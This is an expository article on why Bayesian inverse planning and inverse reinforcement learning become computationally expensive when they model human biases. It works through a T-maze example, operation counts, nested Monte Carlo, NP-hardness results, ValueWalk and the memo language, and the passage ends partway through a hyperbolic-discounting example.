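# The computational cost of inverse planning and its effect on modeling human bias

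## Background: inferring what people want by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The observer models how agents plan, computes what an agent with each possible goal would probably do, and finds the goal whose predicted behavior best matches the observed behavior. Cognitive scientists developed the method in the 2000s to explain how people read one another's intentions. Around 2015, a few AI researchers adopted it because they wanted machines to learn what people value by watching what they choose. Since people often choose badly, these researchers included human biases in the planning model.

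Most of that work was limited to gridworlds (toy maps made of squares) and similar small tasks, and value learning came to rely on methods that do no planning during inference. A likely reason is the amount of computation inverse planning requires, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis about the agent. A maze with six squares is enough to show where this computation comes from.

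### A maze with two goals

In a simple example, a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a café at square 1 and a library at square 5. Square 6 is a dead end below square 3, so the maze is T-shaped. A person starts at square 6, and an observer watches them walk and wants to know whether they are heading for the café or the library.

The observer first needs the maze as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form of a planning problem. An MDP has four parts:

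- The states $s$ are the situations the agent can be in, here the six squares.
- The actions $a$ are left, right, up and down, wherever no wall blocks the move.
- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Moves in this maze always succeed, so every probability is 0 or 1.
- The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each state and stands for what the agent wants. Each move costs 1, a reward of −1, until the person reaches their goal, and after that nothing costs anything.

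Wanting the café and wanting the library then correspond to two different reward functions on the same maze. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and planning means finding a good policy for a given reward function.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the full state and gets only partial information about it from observations. It therefore has to plan over its beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states it might be in. A person who does not know whether the library is open, for example, has to plan this way.

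### Solving the maze

Suppose the person wants the library. The value $V(s)$ of a square is the total reward they can expect from there if they choose well, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

A square's value is the highest total, across the available moves, of the next reward and the discounted value of the square the move leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and in this maze it can be 1.

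The equation defines each value in terms of other values, so nobody can just read the answer off. Value iteration gets around this by guessing. It starts with a value of 0 for every square, computes the right-hand side for each square from the current guesses, takes the results as the new guesses, and repeats until the numbers stop changing:

| Sweep | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (library) | Square 6 |
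| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

A fifth sweep changes nothing. Each square's value is now the negative of its distance from the library, and the correct values have spread outward from the goal one square per sweep. In problems with chance and discounting, the values approach their limits without reaching them exactly, so programs stop once the changes fall below some tolerance. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) swept until no value changed by as much as 0.001.

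The observer uses these values to calculate the worth of each action, $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$. At square 3, going right is worth −1 + (−1) = −2, and going left or down is worth −1 + (−3) = −4.

A perfect planner would always go right here. Real people don't behave like that, and a model that gives zero probability to every slip breaks down at the first one. The usual repair is the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, which Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace back to work by Luce in 1959:

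$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect choice. With $\beta = 1$, a person at square 3 who wants the library goes right with probability 0.787, left with probability 0.107 and back down with probability 0.107. (These values assume that the person will choose perfectly after this one step. Chan and colleagues put the noise inside the Bellman update as well, so that the values of their simulated person allow for later slips.)

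### Running the model backwards

Now the observer can turn to the question they started with. Write $g$ for a goal and $\pi_g$ for the policy of an agent who has that goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after $T$ observed steps:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of goal $g$ before the observer has seen anything. The product is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if $g$ were the goal.

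The person's first step, up from square 6, is the only one available, so it has probability 1 under both goals and the observer learns nothing from it. The person then steps right, which has probability 0.787 under the library goal. Under the café goal, the values run the other way along the corridor, so going right is worth −4 and has probability 0.107. If the observer began with even odds, the library now has probability 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.107), or 0.88. An observer who knew the person was a café regular, and began at 0.8 for the café, would end at 0.65 for the library. The noise setting matters about as much as the prior. Starting from even odds, the library's probability would be 0.98 with $\beta = 2$ and 0.55 with $\beta = 0.1$.

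The Bayesian part took two multiplications and a division. The rest of the work was computing $\pi_g$, which the observer had to do for both the café and the library. The T-maze is symmetric, so one solution is the mirror image of the other, but in an ordinary maze the observer would have to run value iteration again for the second goal. The code notebook *MDP planning and inverse planning* does the same exercise on a 21-by-21 grid with goals in two opposite corners. Its table has 3,528 action values, one for each combination of square, move and goal, and the program recomputes them about a hundred times to score a single observed step.

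### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) established the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposing it as a theory of how human observers infer goals. Volunteers watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, with a gap in it in some versions. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

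Baker and colleagues modeled the maze as an MDP with nine actions (eight directions and staying put) and a penalty for each move proportional to its length. They assumed the agent chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, and compared models with different priors over goals. In M1 the agent has one fixed goal, in M2 the goal can change along the way, and in M3 the agent may have a subgoal to visit first. They compared these models with a simple heuristic, H, which ignores the earlier path and takes the goal to be whatever the latest move pointed toward.

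In the first experiment (16 people, 99 animations), participants judged the alien's goal as its path unfolded. In the second, 16 other people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments.

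| Assumption about goals | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1: one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2: the goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3: there may be a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H: latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does surprisingly well in the first experiment, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of trials accounts for most of its shortfall. Those trials are still informative. In one, the alien walks around a wall that has a gap in it and reaches a point where its recent moves fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. Seeing this requires working out what the alien would have done with a different goal. The heuristic cannot represent that, but all three planning models got the trial right.

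These numbers measure agreement with human observers. The experimenters drew the paths and the aliens had no real goals, so the study doesn't measure how often inverse planning recovers what an agent wants. It also covered only agents who can see their whole environment. Baker and colleagues wanted to use POMDPs to extend the model to beliefs, but one reason they gave for not doing so was that optimal planning in POMDPs is computationally intractable.

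M1 matched people best with $\beta$ at 0.5, which describes a very noisy agent, while M2 did best at 2.0. M1 assumes one fixed goal, so it can only explain a detour as noise. M2's hypothesis space includes a reason for the detour, so its best fit describes a much more competent agent.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists had already posed this problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior in an MDP. They found that a great many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the T-maze, doubling the penalty for every move doesn't change the best path, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal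 behavior leaves the reward undetermined, so they also use behavior under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick one reward function, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a probability for every candidate. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian work has usually made this feasible by considering only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, treats IRL and Bayesian inverse planning as one approach with two names, which is a useful way to see them when considering how much computation they require.

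### Why random noise is a poor model of error

Agents who follow the Boltzmann rule make only random mistakes, each independent of the earlier ones, and worse mistakes are rarer. People, however, often repeat the same mistake. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette.

As a made-up example, suppose that abstaining is worth 2 more than smoking to this person, and $\beta = 1$. The Boltzmann rule then gives a 12% chance of smoking on any given day, so thirty days of smoking in a row have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. If smoking were worth 2 more than abstaining, the same thirty days would have a probability of about 0.02. An observer who started with even odds would end up about $10^{26}$ to 1 in favor of the person preferring to smoke, and every further day of regretted smoking would multiply those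 odds by about seven. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help, because even someone who chose at random would smoke for thirty days straight only about once in a billion tries. The observer becomes more and more certain of a false preference while predicting very well that the person will smoke the next day.

Laidlaw and Dragan describe a related problem with prediction. In their example, a commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but the commuter takes A four days in a row. If the observer already knows the reward function and can't revise it, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts B on the fifth day, because under that model past actions carry no information about the next one once the current state is known. The model is also an odd description of limited minds, since a perfectly Boltzmann agent would need perfect estimates of how good each action is (*Learning the Preferences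 of a Learning Agent*, 2026). Such an agent solves the whole planning problem without error and makes mistakes only when choosing an action.

The rule has stayed in use anyway. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the three most common behavior models in IRL, along with perfect optimality and the related causal entropy maximization, and says the true relation between human preferences and behavior is much more complex than any of them. The rule is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human judgments and trains a system on it. A person compares two outputs, and the Boltzmann rule gives the chance that they pick the better one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from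 the person's real preferences as uniform random noise.

How much does the wrong error model cost? Chan and colleagues measured it with simulated people, for whom they knew the true reward. They described a planner as a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy, and they made biased planners by editing the Bellman equation. A lower $\gamma$ gives a shortsighted person. Stopping value iteration after a few sweeps gives one who sees only that many steps ahead. (A person who stopped after the first sweep in the T-maze table would stand at square 3 and find left and right equally good.) Making good outcomes look likelier than they are gives an optimist. When the observer treated these people as merely noisy, the inferences could come out worse than if the observer had ignored the behavior and kept the prior. In one gridworld, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because the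 larger one lies beyond their horizon, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much.

More hopefully, they also found that an observer who modeled the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often did much better than one who assumed noise. For most of the biases they tried, a correctly modeled biased person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, because biased behavior sometimes varies with the reward when optimal behavior doesn't. These results come from simulations in which the experimenters chose the biases, whereas an observer of a real person isn't told which kind of bias to model.

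A bias model is an explicit description of such a systematic departure from optimal planning, and it was meant to do for the smoker what the subgoal did for the detour. The observer adds a hypothesis on which the person values quitting more but gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. Thirty days of smoking are then quite likely without any real preference for smoking. The smoking alone can't separate this hypothesis from the one on which the person simply likes cigarettes, but other behavior might, such as throwing away a full pack or taking the long way home to avoid the shop. Formally, the observer infers a goal $g$ and a bias $b$ together:

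$$P(g, b \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{g,b}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Evans and colleagues built a model of this type for agents with false beliefs and a weakness for immediate rewards. Their formula adds a prior over biases, $P(b)$, to the earlier one, so the observer infers the bias along with the goal. The added computation comes mainly from the policy, $\pi_{g,b}$, which the observer has to compute separately for every combination of goal and bias. Even two goals and ten possible strengths of impatience require solving twenty planning problems.

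## How the cost multiplies: states, hypotheses, beliefs and nested reasoning

Twenty planning problems are nothing in a maze with six squares, and a patient person could solve them by hand. In larger problems the observer has more planning problems to solve and each one is bigger, and the two effects multiply. A rough count of the arithmetic is enough to see this:

$$\text{operations} \;\approx\; |S| \times |A| \times k \times n \times H$$

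One sweep of value iteration goes through each of the $|S|$ states and, for each of the $|A|$ actions there, adds up the values of the $k$ states where that action might lead. The planner makes $n$ sweeps, and the observer repeats the whole calculation for each of $H$ hypothetical agents.

### A worked count

A grid 14 squares wide and 14 high has 196 states. Suppose the agent has five actions (four directions and staying put) and the floor is slippery, so each action has three possible outcomes. One sweep then takes 196 × 5 × 3 = 2,940 operations. Correct values spread one square per sweep and opposite corners are 26 steps apart, so 30 sweeps is close to the minimum. Working out what one agent would do therefore takes 88,200 operations, which a processor core running a billion operations a second finishes in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

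But the observer doesn't know which agent they are watching. Suppose seven things about the person are unknown: how much they like each of four cafés, how much they mind walking, how impatient they are, and how noisy their choices are. With ten possible values for each unknown, there are $10^7$ possible agents. Scoring them all, a method known as enumeration, takes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ operations, or fifteen minutes. With eight unknowns it takes two and a half hours, with ten it takes ten days, and with twelve it takes nearly three years.

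These figures can change a lot with the details of the model. If noise affects only the final choice, as in the T-maze calculation, the observer can compute the action values once and apply all ten settings of $\beta$ to the same table, which cuts the time from fifteen minutes to a minute and a half. Chan and colleagues put the noise inside the Bellman update, so the values depend on $\beta$ and that saving disappears. Planning can also take longer when the agent is more patient, meaning that $\gamma$ is closer to 1. Each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the largest remaining error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, so cutting the error a thousandfold can take 66 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

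As in the T-maze, Bayes' rule adds almost no computation. Scoring a 40-step walk takes 40 lookups and multiplications per agent, so watching the person for longer adds little. An inference method has a *planner in the loop* if it must solve or simulate a planning problem each time it scores a hypothesis. Here, planning accounts for more than 99.9% of the computation, and the planner must repeat it whenever the world changes. If someone moves a wall, for example, it has to recompute all ten million policies.

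### Adding objects to the map

A bare grid has unusually few states because only the person's position matters. In general, a state has to record everything that affects what can happen next. If the map has a door that can be locked, the planner needs two values for each square, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked. A key that the person may or may not be carrying doubles the count again.

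Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on adventure games with this structure. A player explores a dungeon for treasure, and the state combines the player's position with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key. With $m$ such facts there are $2^m$ combinations for every position. Some illustrative counts for the 14-by-14 grid:

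| Added to the grid | States | Operations to simulate one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 196 | 88,200 |
| One key and one door | 784 | 352,800 |
| Ten yes-or-no facts | 200,704 | 90 million |
| Two boxes that can stand on any square | 7.5 million | 3.4 billion |
| Twenty yes-or-no facts | 206 million | 92 billion |

The last column assumes five actions and 30 sweeps throughout. This understates the cost, because a person who has to fetch a key before opening a door needs a longer plan, and the planner then needs more sweeps. Even so, twenty facts and ten million agents require about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or 29 years. Some biases also enlarge the planner's table of values. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, weights a reward by its delay in a way that requires separate values for each delay.

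In these games, states that differ in a single fact tend to have similar rewards (once the player has picked up the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked). Ramachandran and Amir built that similarity into the prior, which helps the observer learn more from the same behavior but doesn't make the planning table any smaller.

### Planning over beliefs

In all of these counts, the person knows the state of the world. Now suppose there are three cafés and the person doesn't know which are open. There are eight combinations of open and closed, so the person's belief is a set of eight probabilities that add up to 1. There are infinitely many such sets, so a planner that works with tables has to round the probabilities. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, there are 19,448 possible beliefs. Each pairing of a square with a belief now counts as a state, which gives 3.8 million states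 and 1.7 billion operations for one agent. This excludes the extra work of accounting for what the person might see along the way. A fourth café would raise the number of beliefs to 3.3 million.

Inference can take less computation if the person learns for certain whether a café is open as soon as they see it. From any one starting belief, each café is then open, closed or not yet seen, so there are only 27 states of knowledge, and solving for one agent takes 2.4 million operations. But the observer usually doesn't know the starting belief, so the hypotheses have to include different starting beliefs, each with its own solution. The big table covers every starting belief at once. With these numbers, solving separately takes less computation as long as the observer considers fewer than about 720 starting beliefs. Uncertainty about the world therefore adds either states or hypotheses, and the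 observer can choose which.

### One inference inside another

In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum write inverse planning as two nested queries in WebPPL, a language for writing probability models as programs. The inner query, which is the planner, draws an action at random and keeps it only if it leads to the goal, which gives a distribution over sensible actions. The outer query draws a goal and keeps it if an action from the inner query matches the one the observer saw. Each goal that the outer query considers requires another run of the inner query.

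Each further layer of nested reasoning multiplies the work again. If Zoe wants to know where Ali will go, and Ali is trying to predict Zoe, the program needs a model of Zoe's model of Ali's model of Zoe. With ten possibilities at each of four layers, there are 10,000 combinations for a single choice.

Putting everything into one query saves time but gives wrong answers. In an example from the same paper, Zoe wants to avoid Ali, and neither knows where the other is going. A programmer might write a single query that randomly picks a bar for each of them and keeps only the cases where the bars differ. The program then reports a 0% chance that they meet, because the condition restricts both Ali's choice and Zoe's, as if Zoe could control Ali's mind. Zoe's reasoning therefore needs its own query. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of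 Thought*, add that no single Bayesian network, the standard diagram of which variables influence which, can represent this kind of inference about inference.

When there are too many possibilities to enumerate, the usual remedy is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over random samples. With $N$ samples, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$, however many possibilities there are. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out what happens when one such estimate sits inside another. The quantity they wanted has the form

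$$I = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[ f\big(y,\; \mathbb{E}_{z}[\phi(y,z)]\big) \Big]$$

In inverse planning, $y$ could be a hypothetical agent, $z$ a possible future, $\phi$ the payoff to that agent in that future, and $f$ the rule that turns an average payoff into the probability of an action. The observer draws $N$ agents and simulates $M$ futures for each, which takes $T = NM$ samples in total.

A hypothetical choice shows why this is worse than ordinary sampling. A person with $\beta = 1$ can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so under the Boltzmann rule the person chooses it with probability 0.27. Suppose the observer estimates the gamble's value by simulating it once. Half the time they get 2 and compute a probability of 0.73, and half the time they get −2 and compute 0.05. These probabilities average 0.39, and repeating the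 procedure a million times would still give an average of about 0.39. Simulating the gamble four times per estimate lowers the average to 0.30, which is still above the correct 0.27.

Rainforth and colleagues proved that when $f$ is nonlinear, as the Boltzmann rule is, the observer generally has to increase both $N$ and $M$ without limit to reach the right answer. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) attributes many shortcomings of existing probabilistic programming languages to a fixed inner sample count, which keeps the error from falling to zero.

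Even with the best division of samples between the layers, the error falls more slowly than it would without nesting. For $D$ levels of nesting and a smooth $f$, Rainforth and colleagues give a rate of $1/T^{2/(D+2)}$. Dividing the samples evenly gives only $1/T^{1/(D+1)}$. The table shows how many times more samples an observer needs at each rate to cut the mean squared error by a factor of 100.

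| Levels of nesting | Best division of samples | Even division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100 million |

They also found two cases in which the penalty disappears. The first is when the inner average enters the outer calculation linearly, so the two layers can be merged into one. The second is when $y$ can take only finitely many values, say $C$ of them. The observer can then estimate each agent's behavior once with a large sample, instead of estimating it again every time the outer loop draws that agent, and the error falls at the ordinary $1/N$ rate. This suits an observer with a short list of hypotheses. But the observer now has $C$ planning problems to estimate accurately, which brings back the factor $H$ in the total computation.

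### Sampling reward functions instead of listing them

A list is no use at all when every state has its own unknown reward. With ten possible values on each of 196 squares there are $10^{196}$ reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir set the problem up in this way, and they dealt with it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a technique that takes a random walk through the hypothesis space and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, has five steps:

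1. Pick a reward function at random and solve for its best policy.
2. Pick a neighboring reward function, one small step away.
3. Work out what every action would be worth under the new rewards if the agent kept to the old policy.
4. If some action now beats the one the old policy recommends, run the planner again, starting from the old policy.
5. Move to the new reward function with a probability that depends on how its posterior compares with the current one, and return to step 2.

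The sampler needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so it never has to sum over all $10^{196}$ reward functions. Steps 3 and 4 reduce the planning needed. For a fixed policy, the action values are a linear function of the rewards, so they are quick to compute. When the best policy changes, it usually changes slightly, so the planner needs just a few more steps.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior and rewards scaled to be small enough, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which keeps it far below $10^{196}$. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The agents in these tests were imperfect. One learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps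 ahead.

The planner was still in the loop, however, and an MCMC run may call it thousands of times. According to Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How tried to reduce this cost in 2012 by concentrating the computation on states close to the ones the demonstrator visited. Bajgar and colleagues instead turned the calculation around. Getting from rewards to action values takes many sweeps, but getting from action values back to rewards takes one step, because the Bellman equation can be rearranged:

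$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the T-maze, going right from square 3 is worth −2 and the best action at square 4 is worth −1, so the step itself must have a reward of −1. The ValueWalk algorithm walks randomly through action values. For each candidate set of action values, it computes the rewards this way to evaluate the prior, and uses the action values directly to evaluate the likelihood. The calculation is also easy to differentiate if the maximum is replaced with a smooth version, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves to values that are still likely.

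Bajgar and colleagues timed it on three small gridworlds against the original PolicyWalk and a version with the Hamiltonian sampler. They measured the seconds needed for each *effective* sample, which corrects for the similarity between successive MCMC samples.

| Grid | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | PolicyWalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 (9 states) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
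| 6 × 6 (36 states) | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 12 × 12 (144 states) | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and about thirteen minutes with ValueWalk, a 320-fold difference. Based on the middle column, the better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and the remaining factor of 24 comes mostly from removing the planner. The planner's share is likely to grow with the grid, since ValueWalk's time hardly rose between 36 and 144 states, while the time in the middle column more than quadrupled.

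On three standard control tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL, an approximate method from 2021 that fits a distribution of a fixed shape to the rewards, took one to five minutes. But AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are less reliable. On the 9-state grid, where the researchers knew the true rewards, it assigned almost no probability to the true reward of either the goal or the hazard. ValueWalk also needed fewer demonstrations to reach expert-level performance on the control tasks.

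ValueWalk's shortcut would work for only some biased agents. Bajgar and colleagues assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in their experiments. A person with a lower $\gamma$ still has action values that satisfy a Bellman equation, so an observer who knows that $\gamma$ can compute the rewards from those values with as little computation. But the values of someone who looks only three steps ahead come from stopping the sweeps early, and no single step leads from those values back to the rewards. An observer who doesn't know the bias has to sample it too.

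### When planning costs nothing

Inferring someone's goals can be hard even if planning takes no computation. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him go to the kitchen. He finds a sour apple, puts it aside, keeps looking and eats a candy bar. The mother concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. Neither goal alone explains his behavior, so she has to consider combinations of goals. With $k$ goals that a person may or may not have, there are $2^k$ combinations, which is over a billion for thirty goals.

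Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved, in a supplement to a paper, that inferring the best combination is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

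The proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a goal-inference problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$G_1$ or not $G_2$ or not $G_3$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Blokpoel and colleagues make each variable a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each clause an action that the agent takes exactly when the clause is true. The observer sees the agent take every action, so any set of goals that explains this behavior also solves the puzzle. A fast general method for inferring combinations of goals would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

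The result doesn't apply to the three models that Baker and colleagues tested on people, which Blokpoel and colleagues showed to be tractable. Like any NP-hardness result, it also concerns the worst case, and many ordinary instances may be easy. But the proof takes the probability of each action as given and leaves out the planning needed to compute it, so the difficulty adds to everything counted so far.

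A more informative question is what makes the problem hard. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a parameter $\kappa$ if some algorithm solves every input of size $n$ in time proportional to

$$f(\kappa)\, n^c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow as fast as it likes. The explosive part of the cost then depends only on $\kappa$, and large inputs are manageable as long as $\kappa$ is small. Blokpoel and colleagues found two parameters of this kind for goal inference. One is the number of goals the agent may be pursuing at once. The other is the distance of the best explanation from certainty, so the problem is manageable if one combination of goals has a probability close to 1.

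The problem also stays hard when each goal, state and action has only two possible values, and when the observer sees only one action or a great many. More evidence can make the answer clearer, but it isn't guaranteed to make the answer easier to compute unless it makes one explanation nearly certain.

Biases that affect every action would occupy the same place in the model as goals, so adding several of them to the observer's hypothesis space raises the parameter that has to stay small. Blokpoel points out that even approximating the most probable explanation in a general Bayesian network is intractable. Blokpoel also argues that if people use an approximation, then the approximation is the real theory of how they infer goals, and someone still has to show that it is tractable. Yet people do infer goals in a split second, a puzzle that Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) returned to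 in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*.

### Enumeration on graphics processors

Another way to deal with a long list of hypotheses is to evaluate them faster. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a programming language for models of people who reason about other people. A programmer writes that an agent "thinks", "chooses" or "observes" something, and memo's compiler turns the model into operations on large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) run quickly.

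In the worked example, one agent's action values fill a table of 196 squares by five actions. An array program can stack ten million of these tables, with a separate axis for each of the seven unknowns, and update them all together. Within a sweep, no entry depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands at a time, but the sweeps must still run in sequence. memo's documentation describes a further saving: if a result doesn't depend on one of the axes, the program computes it once and reuses it along that axis. It would reuse the action values across settings of the noise parameter $\beta$ whenever noise affects only the final choice. The same approach covers planning over beliefs. According to memo's package page, a POMDP solver takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimized 200-line solver.

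*Building computational models of social cognition in memo* (Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that memo's GPU code typically runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier approaches. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports speedups of 3,000 times or more for some models. Researchers had previously waited days for some results. The compiled programs are also differentiable, so researchers can fit a model's parameters to data by gradient descent instead of trying every combination.

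Still, a 3,000-fold speedup is a constant factor, while the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. In the same computing time, that speedup allows about three more unknowns if each has ten values, or eleven more if each is a yes-or-no fact about the world. The table applies this factor to the worked example only as an illustration, because the measured speedups come from other models and baselines.

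| Unknowns with ten values each | At a billion operations a second | 3,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 15 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 10 days | 5 minutes |
| 13 | 28 years | 3.4 days |
| 16 | 28,000 years | 9 years |

Three more unknowns can be enough for a cognitive scientist, since models of how people interpret one another in an experiment often have only a handful. Several research groups now use memo for such models. memo is less helpful for adding a long list of possible biases to a realistic environment. It can enumerate only finite sets, so its documentation suggests dividing continuous quantities finely and truncating infinite sets, for instance by keeping the million shortest programs when the hypotheses are programs. The documentation recommends other languages for unbounded hypothesis spaces or more sophisticated samplers.

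The program may also run out of memory before it runs out of time. The action values of ten million agents on the 14-by-14 grid take up about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which a large GPU can hold. Adding an eighth unknown raises that to 390 gigabytes, and the program then has to process the agents one batch at a time.

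## Biased planners in a gridworld: the 2016 model of ignorant, inconsistent agents

A bias model has to describe a bias in enough detail for a planner to act on it. At the AAAI conference in February 2016, Evans and colleagues presented a model of agents that can depart from good planning in two ways. The agents can be ignorant, with false or uncertain beliefs about the world, and inconsistent, making plans and later abandoning them. An observer watches one of these agents walk around a small map of restaurants and infers its preferences, beliefs and biases together.

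### Hyperbolic discounting

Most people offered a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days prefer to wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day arrives and they could have the $100 immediately, many change their minds. This example appears in both the 2016 paper and *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan.

Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor $\gamma$, then waiting one more day for 10% more money is worthwhile whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.909, however far off the two dates are. Hyperbolic discounting replaces $\gamma^d$ with

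$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures the person's impatience. This curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. With $k = 1$ per day, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23 today and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, the smaller sum is worth 100 and the larger one 55. The preference flips when the smaller sum is nine days away.

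The observer now has two conflicting choices from the same person and must decide which one reflects what the person values. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as the real preference. This is partly a philosophical decision, since someone could argue that the person on day 30 also knows what they want.

### Alice, Beth and the donut store

A person's plan depends on what they expect to do later as well as on how they discount. Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of agent. A Naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now, while a Sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly.

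The example uses a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. In the book's version, the map is 6 squares by 8, and walls fill all but 20 squares. The starting square is four steps from D1 and five from D2. The cafe is seven steps away by a route that runs right past D2, or nine by a detour that avoids it.

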